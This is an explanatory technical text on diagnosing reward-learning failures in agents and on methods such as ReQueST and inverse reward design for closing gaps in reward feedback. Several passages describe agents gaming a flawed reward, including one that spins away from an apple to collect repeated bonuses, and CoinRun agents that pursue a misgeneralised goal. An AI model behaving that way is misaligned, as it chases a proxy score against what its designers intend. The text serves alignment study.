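When an agent ignores a target that its camera clearly shows, the fault may lie in the reward model, the dynamics model, the search or the policy. The cause is easier to find with a planner, because a developer can save and check its candidate plans, predicted images, predicted rewards and chosen plan. A trained policy only outputs actions, so its developer has to rely more on comparing scores.

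In either case, the developer should save the whole episode up to the failure. The dynamics model that Rahtz and colleagues used in the apple experiment built its internal state from everything the agent had observed so far. If the first image of an episode didn't show the red blocks, the model generated them in arbitrary places. Restarting the model from the last image alone could therefore create errors that were not there when the agent failed.

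### Steering by hand from the failed state

Rahtz and colleagues used two main tools to understand failures. With the first, they started the learned simulator from a state in the failed episode and steered with the keyboard while a graph showed the predicted reward. In their example, an agent walks towards an apple but stops before eating it, so a person steers it the rest of the way. If the apple stays sharp and the predicted reward doesn't rise, the reward model is at fault. If the image deteriorates on the way, the dynamics model is at fault. In some long rollouts, the whole scene became a jumble of colours.

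Besides walking directly to the apple, the person can approach it from the side, or turn away and back to see whether the reward falls and recovers. If the reward rises on one route but not on another, this suggests that the reward model responds to the apple only from certain views.

Interactive probing gave the strongest signal of the methods that Rahtz and colleagues tried for judging reward models, but it was too slow for comparing many models, for example when tuning training settings. It also does not test the planner's search, since a person may find a route with a high predicted reward that was never among the planner's candidates.

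### Inspecting the rejected rollouts

The second tool is to look at the rollouts that the planner generated but did not choose, which is how Rahtz and colleagues explained the apple incident. Different findings point to different causes:

| What the saved rollouts show | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| No candidate leads to the target | Search error |
| A candidate leads there, but the target blurs or vanishes in the predicted images | Dynamics error |
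| The target stays clear, but the predicted reward stays flat | Reward gap |
| The reward rises, but another plan scores higher | A score that is too high elsewhere, or a correct choice |
| The approach scores highest, but the agent does something else | Planner or execution error |

The first two rows are easy to confuse. If the apple vanishes from the predicted images, a plan that would have reached it looks like a walk towards a bare wall. The developer should therefore check where the actions lead, if possible by replaying them in the real environment.

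Search errors can be quite common with a simple planner. In the apple experiment, each candidate started with a random number of turns to one side, from 0 to 100, and then went straight ahead. Suppose all these numbers are equally likely and only 10, 11 or 12 turns to the left point the agent at the apple. Each candidate then has a 1.5% chance of heading for the apple, and there is a 15% chance that none of the 128 candidates does. If the agent ignores the apple at three decisions in a row, and the odds are the same each time, the chance that no candidate led to it at any of them is only 0.3%.

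For the third row, the rollout has to continue until the agent eats the apple, in case the reward arrives only then.

In the fourth row, the developer has to examine the winning plan. It may avoid a hazard next to the apple, in which case the agent was right to choose it, or it may lead to a wall that the reward model scores too high.

The last row covers software bugs, slipping wheels, and plans that the agent starts and then abandons. The 2022 agent carried out 50 of the 100 planned steps before searching again, so it could head towards a distant apple and drop the plan halfway. The rollouts from its next decision would show why it did so.

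### Scoring a good run and the agent's run

A trained policy has no rejected rollouts, but its developer can still compare its score with that of a better run. In his Stanford lecture *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Andrew Ng explains the method with a model helicopter. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a controller in a simulator to minimise the squared distance between the helicopter's actual and desired positions. The controller then flies much worse than a human pilot.

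It should have flown well if the simulator was accurate, the algorithm really minimised the cost and a low cost meant good flying. Ng checks these conditions in order:

1. If the controller flies well in simulation but not in reality, the simulator is at fault.
2. Otherwise, compare the costs of the pilot's flying and the controller's. If the pilot's cost is lower, the algorithm has failed to minimise it.
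3. If the pilot's cost is the same or higher, the cost function is wrong, because it does not favour the better flying.

With a reward instead of a cost, the inequalities change direction. Let h be a good human run, a the agent's run, R̂ the predicted return and R the true return. Given that R(h) > R(a),

$$\hat R(h) > \hat R(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the optimiser failed}, \qquad \hat R(h) \le \hat R(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the reward is wrong}$$

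In the earlier example, the reward model didn't respond to the apple, and walking to the apple earned 1.27 while facing the wall earned 1.90. A person who walks to the apple therefore scores lower than the agent that faces the wall, which shows that the reward is wrong. With the working reward model, the same walk earns 35.7, so if an agent still faced the wall, the fault would be in the optimisation.

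The better run can come from a person or from another trained system. In another version of the lecture, Ng applies the same test to two spam filters. If the filter that works better in practice scores lower on the objective used to train the other, the objective is wrong. In the cliff edge arenas, the conventional agent ate all three apples, so its runs could have served as the better runs. The learned reward for Tien and colleagues' spoon-feeding robot failed this test because it gave the worse policy a higher return than the better one.

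The reward model can be faulty even when the optimiser has failed. Suppose the search is so poor that the agent finds only a plan worth 0.95, while the human run earns the same 1.27 as before. The reward model still doesn't respond to the apple, and a better search would take the agent to the wall. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison after each repair.

Both runs must start from the same state, and the developer should score them with the horizon and discount the agent used. Suppose the planner looks 100 steps ahead, and a person first walks to the button that opens the gate. The person's run may score badly over 100 steps but well over the whole episode. If the developer scores the whole episode, they will blame the planner for missing something beyond its horizon. Scoring only 100 steps avoids this, but it can make the reward model look wrong when the real problem may be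 the short horizon. This is because the comparison tests the whole objective, which includes the horizon and any hand-written bonus as well as the reward model.

A planner uses only predicted images, so a fair comparison with a person's run means putting the person's actions through the dynamics model and scoring the images it predicts. If the person's run scores higher than the planner's on real camera images but lower on predicted ones, the fault lies in the predicted images or in how the reward model scores them.

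Ng's first check is harder to apply to a learned simulator. Rahtz and colleagues could not reliably test their agent over whole episodes in their simulator, because the simulator did not stay coherent for that long or match the real arena closely enough. Only short stretches were useful.

### Replacing one part at a time

Ng recommends measuring how much each part of a system contributes to its errors by replacing each part's output with the correct answer, one part after another. In his invented example, a face recognition system is right 85% of the time. Perfect background removal raises this to 85.1%, and adding perfect face detection raises it to 91%. The remaining replacements bring it to 100% in smaller steps, so face detection deserves attention first. The order can matter because each gain depends on which parts the developer has already replaced.

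For an agent that ignores an apple, the developer can make three such replacements. The first replaces predicted images with real ones. The agent returns to the state where it failed and carries out a rejected plan that leads to the apple, and the reward model scores the camera images. If the reward now rises, the predicted images caused at least part of the failure.

The second is to use the true reward instead of the learned one. This is difficult with a learned simulator. The game can award a point for eating an apple because it stores the positions of the agent and the apple, but a predicted image comes with no such record. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) points out that a flawed dynamics model may generate states for which the reward function is undefined. One solution is to have the planner test its candidates in the game itself, once with the true reward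 and once with the learned reward. Since neither trial uses the dynamics model, any difference must come from the reward. Another is to have a person score the predicted rollouts.

If the system uses a trained policy, the developer has to train a second policy on the true reward, as Tien and colleagues did for their simulated robots.

The third replacement is a larger search. The developer can try ten times as many candidates and allow new kinds of plan, such as ones with a second turn, which the 2022 planner lacked. If the agent now goes to the apple, the old search was too narrow. If its behaviour gets worse, the search has probably found more plans with wrong scores, which points to the reward model or the dynamics model.

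When none of these replacements helps on its own, there may be two faults, so the developer should also try replacements in pairs. For example, if the reward is flat and no candidate reaches the apple, neither a wider search nor a correct reward will help alone.

### An agent that turns away to collect a bonus

An agent can turn away from an apple because the reward model responds strongly to it. In the apple experiment, the agent sometimes walked up to an apple and then turned sharply away, and so got the 100-point bonus for eating one.

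Suppose the agent stands right in front of an apple, a full turn takes 40 steps, and the apple leaves the image after 10. If the agent plans to keep turning for 100 steps, it will lose sight of the apple at steps 10, 50 and 90, and the plan earns 90 + 61 + 40 = 191 points in discounted bonuses. A plan to eat the apple after 5 steps earns only 95 points, and the agent then has to find another apple, so it will keep spinning instead.

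Ng's comparison would show that the total reward is wrong, since the spinning agent scores higher than a person who eats the apple. But the error is in the bonus rule, not the network, so collecting more sketches of apples would not help.

The predicted rewards from just before the turn help separate this case from a reward gap. If they never reached the bonus threshold of 0.7, turning away could not have earned a bonus. A 100-step plan can earn at most about 63 points without a bonus, so a higher total score must include one. The most direct check is to score all the saved rollouts again without the bonus. If a plan that stays close to the apple now ranks first, the bonus caused the turn. If the predicted reward is still flat during the approach, there is also a reward gap.

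### Clear to the camera but blurred in the rollout

The decision table assumes that the target is either clear or lost in the predicted images. But it may be blurred and still recognisable to a person, while the reward model gives it no value. The error then comes from both the dynamics model and the reward model. In such cases, it helps to check how the reward model scores real images of the same approach and whether a person can recognise the target in the predicted images.

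| Predicted reward on real images | Apple in the predicted images | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Recognisable | Reward model cannot handle the blur |
| Rises | Not recognisable | Dynamics model |
| Flat | Recognisable | Reward gap on both kinds of image |
| Flat | Not recognisable | Possibly both models |

A rise in predicted reward on real images is stronger evidence than a flat result. Rahtz and colleagues trained their reward model only on images generated by the dynamics model, so sharp camera images differed from its training data. It might have failed on them even if it responded correctly to the images used during planning.

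Either a sharper simulator or a reward model that recognises a blurred apple would solve the problem in the first row. It is more useful to ask which repair takes less work and is less likely to cause other errors than to ask which model is the real cause. For example, a reward model that accepts every green smear as an apple would make the agent pursue apples that do not exist.

Whether a reward of 0 is an error also depends on the feedback rules. If they count a half-missing or distorted apple as absent, as the contractor's did, a reward model that gives such an apple 0 is correct under those rules, even though the agent then ignores a real apple. The developer should therefore check the predicted images against the rules before concluding that the reward model is wrong.

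A developer could measure how much blur the reward model tolerates by blurring a real image in small steps and noting when the response disappears. If that level of blur is common in the rollouts, the same failure will probably happen in many other scenes.

These checks would have helped to explain the 2022 incident, but Rahtz and colleagues do not report scoring real images of the rejected approach.

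### CoinRun and goal misgeneralisation

A trained policy can ignore a target even if the reward was correct throughout training. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use that term for an agent that can achieve the intended goal in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal. During training, both goals led to the same good results.

The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points, worth 10. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and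 continued to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin still collects it fairly often, because the coin is often in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. They think the agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

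Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline: how often a policy would hit the coin if the coin were invisible. Their agent missed the coin less often than such a policy would, so the coin may have had some influence on it. They also found that randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Scoring the failed run with the reward used in training distinguishes a reward gap from goal misgeneralisation. According to Langosco and colleagues, unintended behaviour scores highly on that reward when the reward is misspecified, and poorly when the goal has misgeneralised. The agent that turned away from the apple was following the plan with the highest predicted reward, which points to a reward gap. Running past the coin is goal misgeneralisation, because the agent earns 0 points when it could have earned 10.

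A low score could also mean that the agent has not learned to play, so the developer should check that it does well in training levels and still acts competently in the new ones. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and has learned to follow an expert partner. When they turned its camera image upside down, the agent got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that partner and was penalised repeatedly.

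Their definition also requires that the agent could learn the intended task quickly relative to learning it from scratch. Armstrong and colleagues provide some evidence for this in CoinRun. After they trained their agent for another 100,000 steps, a two-thousandth of the original training, with an estimated reward that favoured the coin, it got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. The estimate came from a proprietary algorithm, with a person choosing between two candidate rewards, so other researchers cannot easily check the result.

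Langosco and colleagues also tested a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lack of skill. They compared how probable a path is if the agent is pursuing a goal, averaged over all possible goals, with how probable it is if the agent is following an arbitrary rule that reacts only to what is in front of it. In a small grid, a path to the wrong place had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for a path that wandered after the agent's capabilities failed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

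An agent with a correct reward can also neglect task-relevant objects. In a grid game that Shah and colleagues describe, the agent gains a point for eating an apple and loses one for colliding with a monster. Shields protect it but earn no points. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields made sense. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent continued to favour shields after the monsters had gone and ate fewer apples than an agent trained on long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes solved the problem.

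A developer can mistake goal misgeneralisation for a reward gap by testing the critic instead of the reward model. Many algorithms train a critic to estimate how much reward the policy will collect from a given state. Langosco and colleagues showed their critic 950 images from CoinRun, with and without a coin. The coin made no discernible difference to the critic's estimates, although the reward for taking it was correct. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level. The policy didn't behave as the estimates would suggest either. When the experimenters made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave its highest values just before the wall.

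With a learned reward, both faults can come from the same omission in the training levels. If people had only judged clips in which the coin lay next to the wall, the reward model might have learned to reward the wall. The developer can tell the faults apart by using the reward model to score two runs in a level with the coin elsewhere, one that takes the coin and one that runs to the wall. If the run to the wall scores at least as high, there is a reward gap. If taking the coin scores higher and the agent still runs to the wall, the error is in the policy. Goal misgeneralisation cannot explain the 2022 incident, because that agent had no trained policy, only a planner that scored random candidates.

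The intended goal isn't always clear in a new scene. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Whether this is a mistake depends on whether the person who set the task cared about the colour or the shape, and the training reward is consistent with both.

### What each test needs

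| Test | Requirements | Unavailable or unreliable when |
|---|---|---|
| Steering by hand | A learned simulator and a person to steer | The agent has no dynamics model, or the images fall apart |
| Inspecting rejected rollouts | Saved plans, predicted images and scores | The agent uses a trained policy, or its dynamics model produces no images |
| Ng's comparison | A better run from the same start | Nobody can do the task with the agent's body and controls |
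| Real images | A way back to the failed state | The scene has changed, or the plan is dangerous |
| True reward | A program that knows the true state, or a person who scores the runs | Nobody can write the reward and the runs are too many to score by hand |
| Larger search | Computing time | The agent uses a trained policy |
| Score on the training reward | A reward that is valid in the new scene | The intended goal is unclear there |

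Only the true-reward test needs a reward written as a program, and sometimes a person can supply the reward instead. Ng's comparison only requires someone to judge which of two runs was better. For a robot, the good run should come from a person steering the robot, because a video of a human hand picking up the cup would be unlike the reward model's training data.

In the apple experiment, a person could watch all 128 rollouts of a single decision in less than four minutes at normal speed. Scoring them all with sketches would take more than six hours, since the contractor took about 90 seconds to sketch 50 steps. Scoring only the chosen plan and a few that lead to the apple is more practical.

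A larger search mainly requires more computing time. Rahtz and colleagues used 50 machines and needed about 15 minutes per episode, or 50 seconds per decision. Searching ten times as many candidates on the same machines would take about two and a half hours per episode.

Replaying a rejected plan in the real environment may also be unsafe, for example if the plan leads over the cliff edge. A person can walk the same route more carefully and record the images, or stop the agent before the edge.

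A developer who wants to know how common each cause is should apply these tests to a random sample of failures. A sample of the most striking videos would probably include too many agents that turn away from an apple and too few that pass one at a distance because the predicted reward rose too little.

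## Closing the gap

Once tests have shown that a robot neglects an apple because of its reward model, the developer has to decide what to change. Balancing the batches makes better use of the examples of apples already in the data. FERL adds a feature that the robot lacks, while relabelled negatives and re-rendering keep a robot from earning reward with the wrong object. None of these methods searches for situations that the feedback has missed.

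### Four kinds of imagined query

ReQueST searches in a learned simulator. It generates imagined clips that score highly on one of four measures, and a person then labels them:

- Uncertainty, measured by how much several reward models disagree about the clip.
- High predicted reward, which exposes bad behaviour that the model scores too high.
- Low predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour.
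- Novelty, measured by the distance from the clips that people have already labelled.

For a clip τ, the search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where J is one of the four measures and p is the probability of the clip according to the simulator. A large λ keeps the clips realistic, while a λ of 0 allows strange ones that may tell the model more but that a person may be unable to judge.

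Reddy and colleagues tested this with simulated users on three tasks. In the first, a classifier must recognise the handwritten digits 0 to 4, although its training environment contains only 5 to 9. In the second, an agent must reach a goal in the lower left of a square. It starts near the goal during training, but in the test it starts in the opposite corner, close to a trap. The third task is the 2D racing game, with the same starting conditions in training and testing. The comparison methods could collect labels only for behaviour in the training environment, either from random actions or from an agent that followed the current predicted reward.

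ReQueST's final performance was at least twice that of the comparison methods. In the navigation task, its reward model detected every unsafe state and the agent never entered the trap. The other reward models detected none, and their agents failed 75% of the time. But when the digit and navigation tests used the same starting conditions as training, ReQueST did no better than the other methods and sometimes worse. Labels from real behaviour were more useful there because that behaviour already included everything important.

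The navigation task also shows how a query for high reward corrects a false positive. The early labels marked states in the lower left as neutral and states a little further up and to the right as good, so the reward model at first gave its highest scores to the far upper right corner. The query selected that corner, the simulated user labelled it neutral, and the error disappeared.

But the missing object in this task was a trap. A few labelled demonstrations had included the goal from the start, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether ReQueST can find a goal that the reward model does not respond to. The trap was also unusually easy to find, since a query could move the agent from its starting point to any position in a single step.

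### Why an ignored apple is hard to find

An ignored apple would probably be harder to find, although these experiments did not test this. Suppose a reward model gives 0.6 to a shiny wall, -0.8 to a hazard and 0 to everything else, including apples. The queries for high and low reward lead to the wall and the hazard, respectively. After a person corrects the wall's score, the apple still has the same score as hundreds of neutral scenes, so the search reaches it only by luck.

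| Fault | High reward | Low reward | Uncertainty | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall scored too high | Likely to find it | Unlikely | If the models disagree | If the wall looks unfamiliar |
| Apple scored below neutral | Unlikely | Likely to find it | If the models disagree | If the apple looks unfamiliar |
| Apple scored as neutral | Unlikely | Unlikely | If the models disagree | If the apple looks unfamiliar |

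A weak response is easier to repair than no response. If the reward model gives the apple 0.05 and other neutral scenes 0, the query for high reward will return the apple once people have corrected everything that scores higher.

Rahtz and colleagues used only the queries for high and low reward. If the 200 clips in their second round had been chosen at random, about four would have shown the agent eating an apple. If the reward model ignores apples, a search for extreme scores may find even fewer.

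Uncertainty can reveal the apple only if the reward models disagree about it. Suppose each of four networks gives a 2% probability that approaching the apple is good. Their disagreement is 0, so a search for disagreement won't favor showing the apple to anyone. If one network gives 90% instead, the disagreement rises to 0.40 on ReQueST's measure, the average KL divergence between each network and their mean. Reddy and colleagues trained all their networks on the same labels and varied only the random seed, so a gap in the labels can lead every network to the same wrong answer.

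Christiano and colleagues instead trained each of their three networks on a different random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement. If just one of 500 comparisons reveals the apple's value, there is about a 70% chance that at least one network trains on it and at least one does not, which could make them disagree. Resampling makes no difference if none of the comparisons reveals the apple's value.

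The evidence on uncertainty queries is mixed. Removing them made ReQueST worse in the digit and navigation tasks. But Christiano and colleagues found that choosing queries by disagreement was worse than choosing them at random in some tasks. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) saw no improvement over random choice and stopped using disagreement, partly because the extra networks slowed training.

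Choosing queries by novelty does not depend on the predicted reward, so it can find a scene with an apple that every network ignores. But most unfamiliar scenes are irrelevant. In the racing game, the novelty queries showed a stationary car because the labelled clips mostly showed a moving one. In the digit task, they produced grainy versions of the same few digits, which helped at first but wasted labels later. A small apple may also change the simulator's internal description of a scene so little that the scene does not count as new.

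All four queries need a simulator that can generate the missing situation. In the digit task, Reddy and colleagues had trained theirs on all ten digits, but a simulator trained without examples of an apple behind a gate is unlikely to generate one.

If the agent uses a planner, the plans it rejected are another source of clips. In the apple incident, at least one rejected plan led to the apple. If 5 of the 128 candidates did, a random sample of 20 would have a 58% chance of including at least one of them, regardless of how the reward model scores apples. At the contractor's speed, sketching all 20 would take about an hour. This idea is drawn from the incident and has not been tested in an experiment, but it needs no new simulator or uncertainty estimate.

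### Feedback while the agent learns

People can also judge clips of the agent's behaviour as it learns, which lets them correct the scores for new behaviour when it appears. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared this method with a version that collected all of its feedback at the start of training. That version performed poorly. In Pong, a table tennis video game, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, so the same volley could go on forever.

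Christiano and colleagues explain that the agent's behaviour changed during training, so a reward model trained on early clips captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, this probably happened because an untrained agent rarely scores, so early clips contain many lost points and few won ones.

The labour was fairly cheap in these experiments. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, or between 30 minutes and 5 hours for a whole task. For an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons would have cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing. But people had to be available throughout training, and when they worked at uneven rates, their labels could cluster in a narrow range of situations.

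The more serious limitation is that the agent determines what people see. An agent that gets no reward for apples has no reason to approach them, so its clips contain few apples and the reward model stays unresponsive to them. One of the comparison methods in ReQueST's navigation task had this problem. It collected labels while the agent followed the current predicted reward, but the agent started far from the trap and rarely went there.

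In the apple arena, even random movement leads to an apple fairly often, so feedback during learning would probably have helped with the two apples in the open. The gated apple is harder to reach by accident.

### Demonstrations of rare successes

A person who knows the task can show the agent situations that it would not reach alone. Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games. Their agent first learned to imitate an expert's play, then used reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on comparisons between clips of its behaviour. Because the agent started with some of the expert's skills, the clips included successes that a beginner would rarely achieve.

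Agents without demonstrations made no progress in *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, two games that require a lot of exploration. In *Q\*bert*, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. A fifth of the demonstrations, often a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement in the games where demonstrations helped.

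Ibarz and colleagues also used the demonstrations to train the reward model directly. They paired clips of the agent's early behaviour with clips of the expert and automatically marked the expert's clip as better. They added two of these automatic comparisons for each one a person made at the start. In *Private Eye*, using only comparisons of the agent's own behaviour seriously harmed an agent that had learned by imitation, and the automatic comparisons prevented this.

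Automatic comparisons can be wrong. An expert on the way to a distant apple may face a bare wall for two seconds, and that clip is not better than one in which a beginner happens to eat an apple. The reward model could also learn to recognise the expert's smooth movements instead of the apple. Poor demonstrations can do harm too, as in the racing game *Enduro*, where the trained agents played better than the expert in every condition and demonstrations made the results worse.

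In the apple experiment, the contractors' recordings for the dynamics model already contained suitable demonstrations. Replaying some of the contractors' actions in the learned simulator would have produced many more clips with apples than random actions did. These clips would have been similar to the human-driven ones that Kazantzidis and colleagues later used.

### Coverage that improves with each batch

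The experiments by Christiano and Ibarz used small networks and, in most cases, simulated feedback. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical result that helps explain why fresh feedback can be so much more efficient than a fixed dataset. The result applies to language models that learn directly from comparisons of their own answers, without a separate reward model. If each batch of comparisons is large enough, the updated model's answers cover the target behaviour better than the old model's did. The next batch is then more informative, which improves the model again.

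They measure coverage with a number C, the smallest number for which

$$V(\pi^*) \preceq C\,V(\pi)$$

V(π) describes how much the features of the answers vary under the current policy π, and V(π\*) describes the same for the target policy. The inequality has to hold in every direction of the feature space. A large C means that, in some direction, the features vary a lot under the target policy but hardly at all under the current one.

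Let ε be the acceptable error and R the maximum distance between the starting policy and the target, and let C be the worst value within that distance. Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the required numbers of comparisons are

$$n_{\text{fixed}} \approx \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad n_{\text{fresh}} \approx \max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

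With C = 1,000, R = 4 and ε = 0.1, a fixed dataset from the starting policy needs about 100,000 comparisons, while fresh batches need about 3,700 in total. Poor coverage increases the number of comparisons a fixed dataset needs for every gain in precision, but with fresh batches it adds comparisons only at the start of learning.

But the first batch has to contain roughly C comparisons. C can be enormous if the starting policy almost never does what the target policy does, as with a robot that never approaches an apple. Smaller batches may then never begin to improve coverage.

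To avoid this, Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from a fixed set of examples designed to vary in every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough, and the number of comparisons no longer depends on C. The design requires a known list of features, so it would not transfer easily to a reward model that works from pixels. The theory also assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. In experiments with language models, fresh comparisons worked better than fixed ones, but Kim and colleagues did not test robots.

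### Questions about what the teacher overlooked

A robot can also work out what its teacher neglected and ask about that. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person first demonstrates a task, such as carrying a mug of coffee past a laptop and another person. The teacher may keep the mug away from the laptop but pay little attention to its distance from the person. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of features, which the robot sorts into those the teacher demonstrated well, those the teacher overlooked, and those irrelevant to the task. It uses an earlier variance-based method to detect the overlooked features from the demonstrations, and a language model to help identify the irrelevant ones.

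The robot then revises its beliefs about the weights:

- For well-demonstrated features, it keeps what it learned.
- For overlooked features, it discards what it learned and treats every weight as equally plausible.
- For irrelevant features, it assumes that the weight is close to 0.

Next, it asks the person to choose between pairs of movements. It selects the pairs whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most, most of which now differ in an overlooked feature. It can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that.

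Discarding the old belief matters because a confident mistake takes many answers to correct. Suppose careless demonstrations lead the robot to believe that the weight for distance from the person is -0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, when the true weight is positive. In the Bradley-Terry model, a comparison between two movements that differ by 2 in this feature adds at most 1 to the precision of the estimate. The mistaken belief has a precision of 1/0.2² = 25, so matching it takes at least 25 answers. With a flat prior, the first few answers determine the estimate. A flat prior also makes the robot ask about the feature, which a confident belief would discourage.

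In simulations with two scenes and every combination of one or two overlooked features, this approach improved the quality of the learned reward by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard question selection. The largest gain, 30.8%, came after four questions in a scene where the teacher had overlooked both the distance from a person and whether a kitchen utensil pointed at them.

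Twelve people then took part in a study with the coffee task. Each tried all four combinations of old or revised beliefs, with or without explanations, and answered ten questions per task. Revising the beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and they worked even better together (p = 0.002). The explanations also made the questions easier to answer, but participants did not clearly prefer having them, and some disliked focusing on one feature when they wanted to balance several.

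The simulations support that complaint. When the teacher had overlooked only one feature, explanations helped at first, but the learned reward later got worse. Answers that concern only the distance from the person do not show how important that distance is compared with staying away from the laptop.

The study also gave the robot the correct list of overlooked features, so it tested the robot's questions but not its ability to detect those features. In the simulations, the robot sometimes wrongly classified a feature as overlooked, discarded a good belief as a result, and then needed more answers to recover. Merker and colleagues compared their participants' workload with that of a separate group who had corrected a robot by physically guiding its arm. Answering questions was much less physically demanding (3.8 versus 31.7 on the workload scale), but the difference in overall workload was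 not statistically significant.

This method is well suited to a coverage gap because it does not require the reward model to detect that a feature is missing. But it needs a list of candidate features that includes the neglected one, and a network that works from pixels has no such list.

### Which states to label

Sometimes the recordings already contain every relevant situation, but people have time to label only some of them with rewards. *Which Rewards Matter?* (Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) studies which ones to label. In most of its experiments, an unlabelled situation gets a reward of 0, so an unlabelled apple automatically has no value. A policy then learns from the partly labelled recordings.

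The table shows average returns in two small test environments when people label 30% of the states. In TwoRooms, the agent has to get through a rarely visited chokepoint between two regions. In CliffWalk, it has to avoid a cliff.

| How the states are chosen | TwoRooms | CliffWalk |
|---|---|---|
| Often visited in the recordings | 0.1 | -462 |
| Often visited by the latest policy | 0.1 | -93 |
| Often visited at first, then close to the most valuable state | 0.1 | -370 |
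| At random, all states equally likely | 0.5 | -1,275 |
| Best possible choice | 1.0 | -84 |

Random selection is best in TwoRooms because it treats the rare chokepoint like any other state. In CliffWalk it is by far the worst, and labels are most useful in the states the latest policy visits. Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best everywhere. The button and the gated apple resemble the chokepoint because the agent rarely visits them but cannot complete the task without them. This is a reason to give rare situations a fixed share of the labels.

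The best selections included states along the best route, states next to it from which the agent could recover after a mistake, and dangerous states. Finding such a selection directly takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to train and test a policy for each candidate. Adding one state at a time came close to the best result, but with 1,000 states and 100 labels it would still take up to about 100,000 tests.

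These experiments do not use a reward model. Each label applies only to one state, whereas a network that learns from one view of an apple may also recognise other views. A learned reward may therefore need a very different number of labels, but rare states could still be missed.

### Caution when the reward is unknown

Even with a good search, an agent will eventually meet something that no one has judged. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat its given reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a complete definition. In the paper's example, Alice designs a reward for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She does not think of lava, and her test environments contain none. When the robot meets lava, the reward it calculates there is meaningless, and the robot may drive straight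 through.

The key assumption is that Alice chose her reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features with weights w, and Alice's reward has weights w̃, then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where φ̃ contains the average feature totals that the robot collects when it follows Alice's reward in her test environments. The number β expresses how good a designer she is, Z(w) is a normalising factor, and P(w) is the robot's belief before it saw her reward. Since the test environments contain no lava, the weight for lava has no effect on the fraction. Alice's reward therefore tells the robot nothing about lava, even if she gave it a weight of 0.

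The robot then plans cautiously. Suppose crossing the lava is worth 7 points if lava is harmless, going round it is worth 4, and the lava's effect could be anything from -15 to +15. Crossing could then be worth as little as -8, so the robot goes round. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of this rule, in which the planner considers the worst case for each state or for the whole route, or compares each state with a familiar reference.

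In small grid worlds, this approach did much better than following the designed reward literally. It also worked in versions where the designer had not built a feature for lava and the robot had to reason from raw observations. The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Calculating Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for every reward Alice might have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used approximations. The robot also needs to know which environments Alice had in mind.

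Like the cautious method that Zhu and colleagues analysed, this rule does not help with a neglected apple. If the apple could be worth anything from -5 to +5 and walking away is worth 0, the robot walks away.

The uncertainty is more useful if it leads the robot to ask someone. *Inverse Reward Design* mentions this option, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops it into a method for questioning the designer. One answer about the apple could replace the range from -5 to +5 with a positive value. But the robot has to detect its uncertainty first, and a single network's output of 0 for an apple could mean either that people judged apples worthless or that they never judged them.
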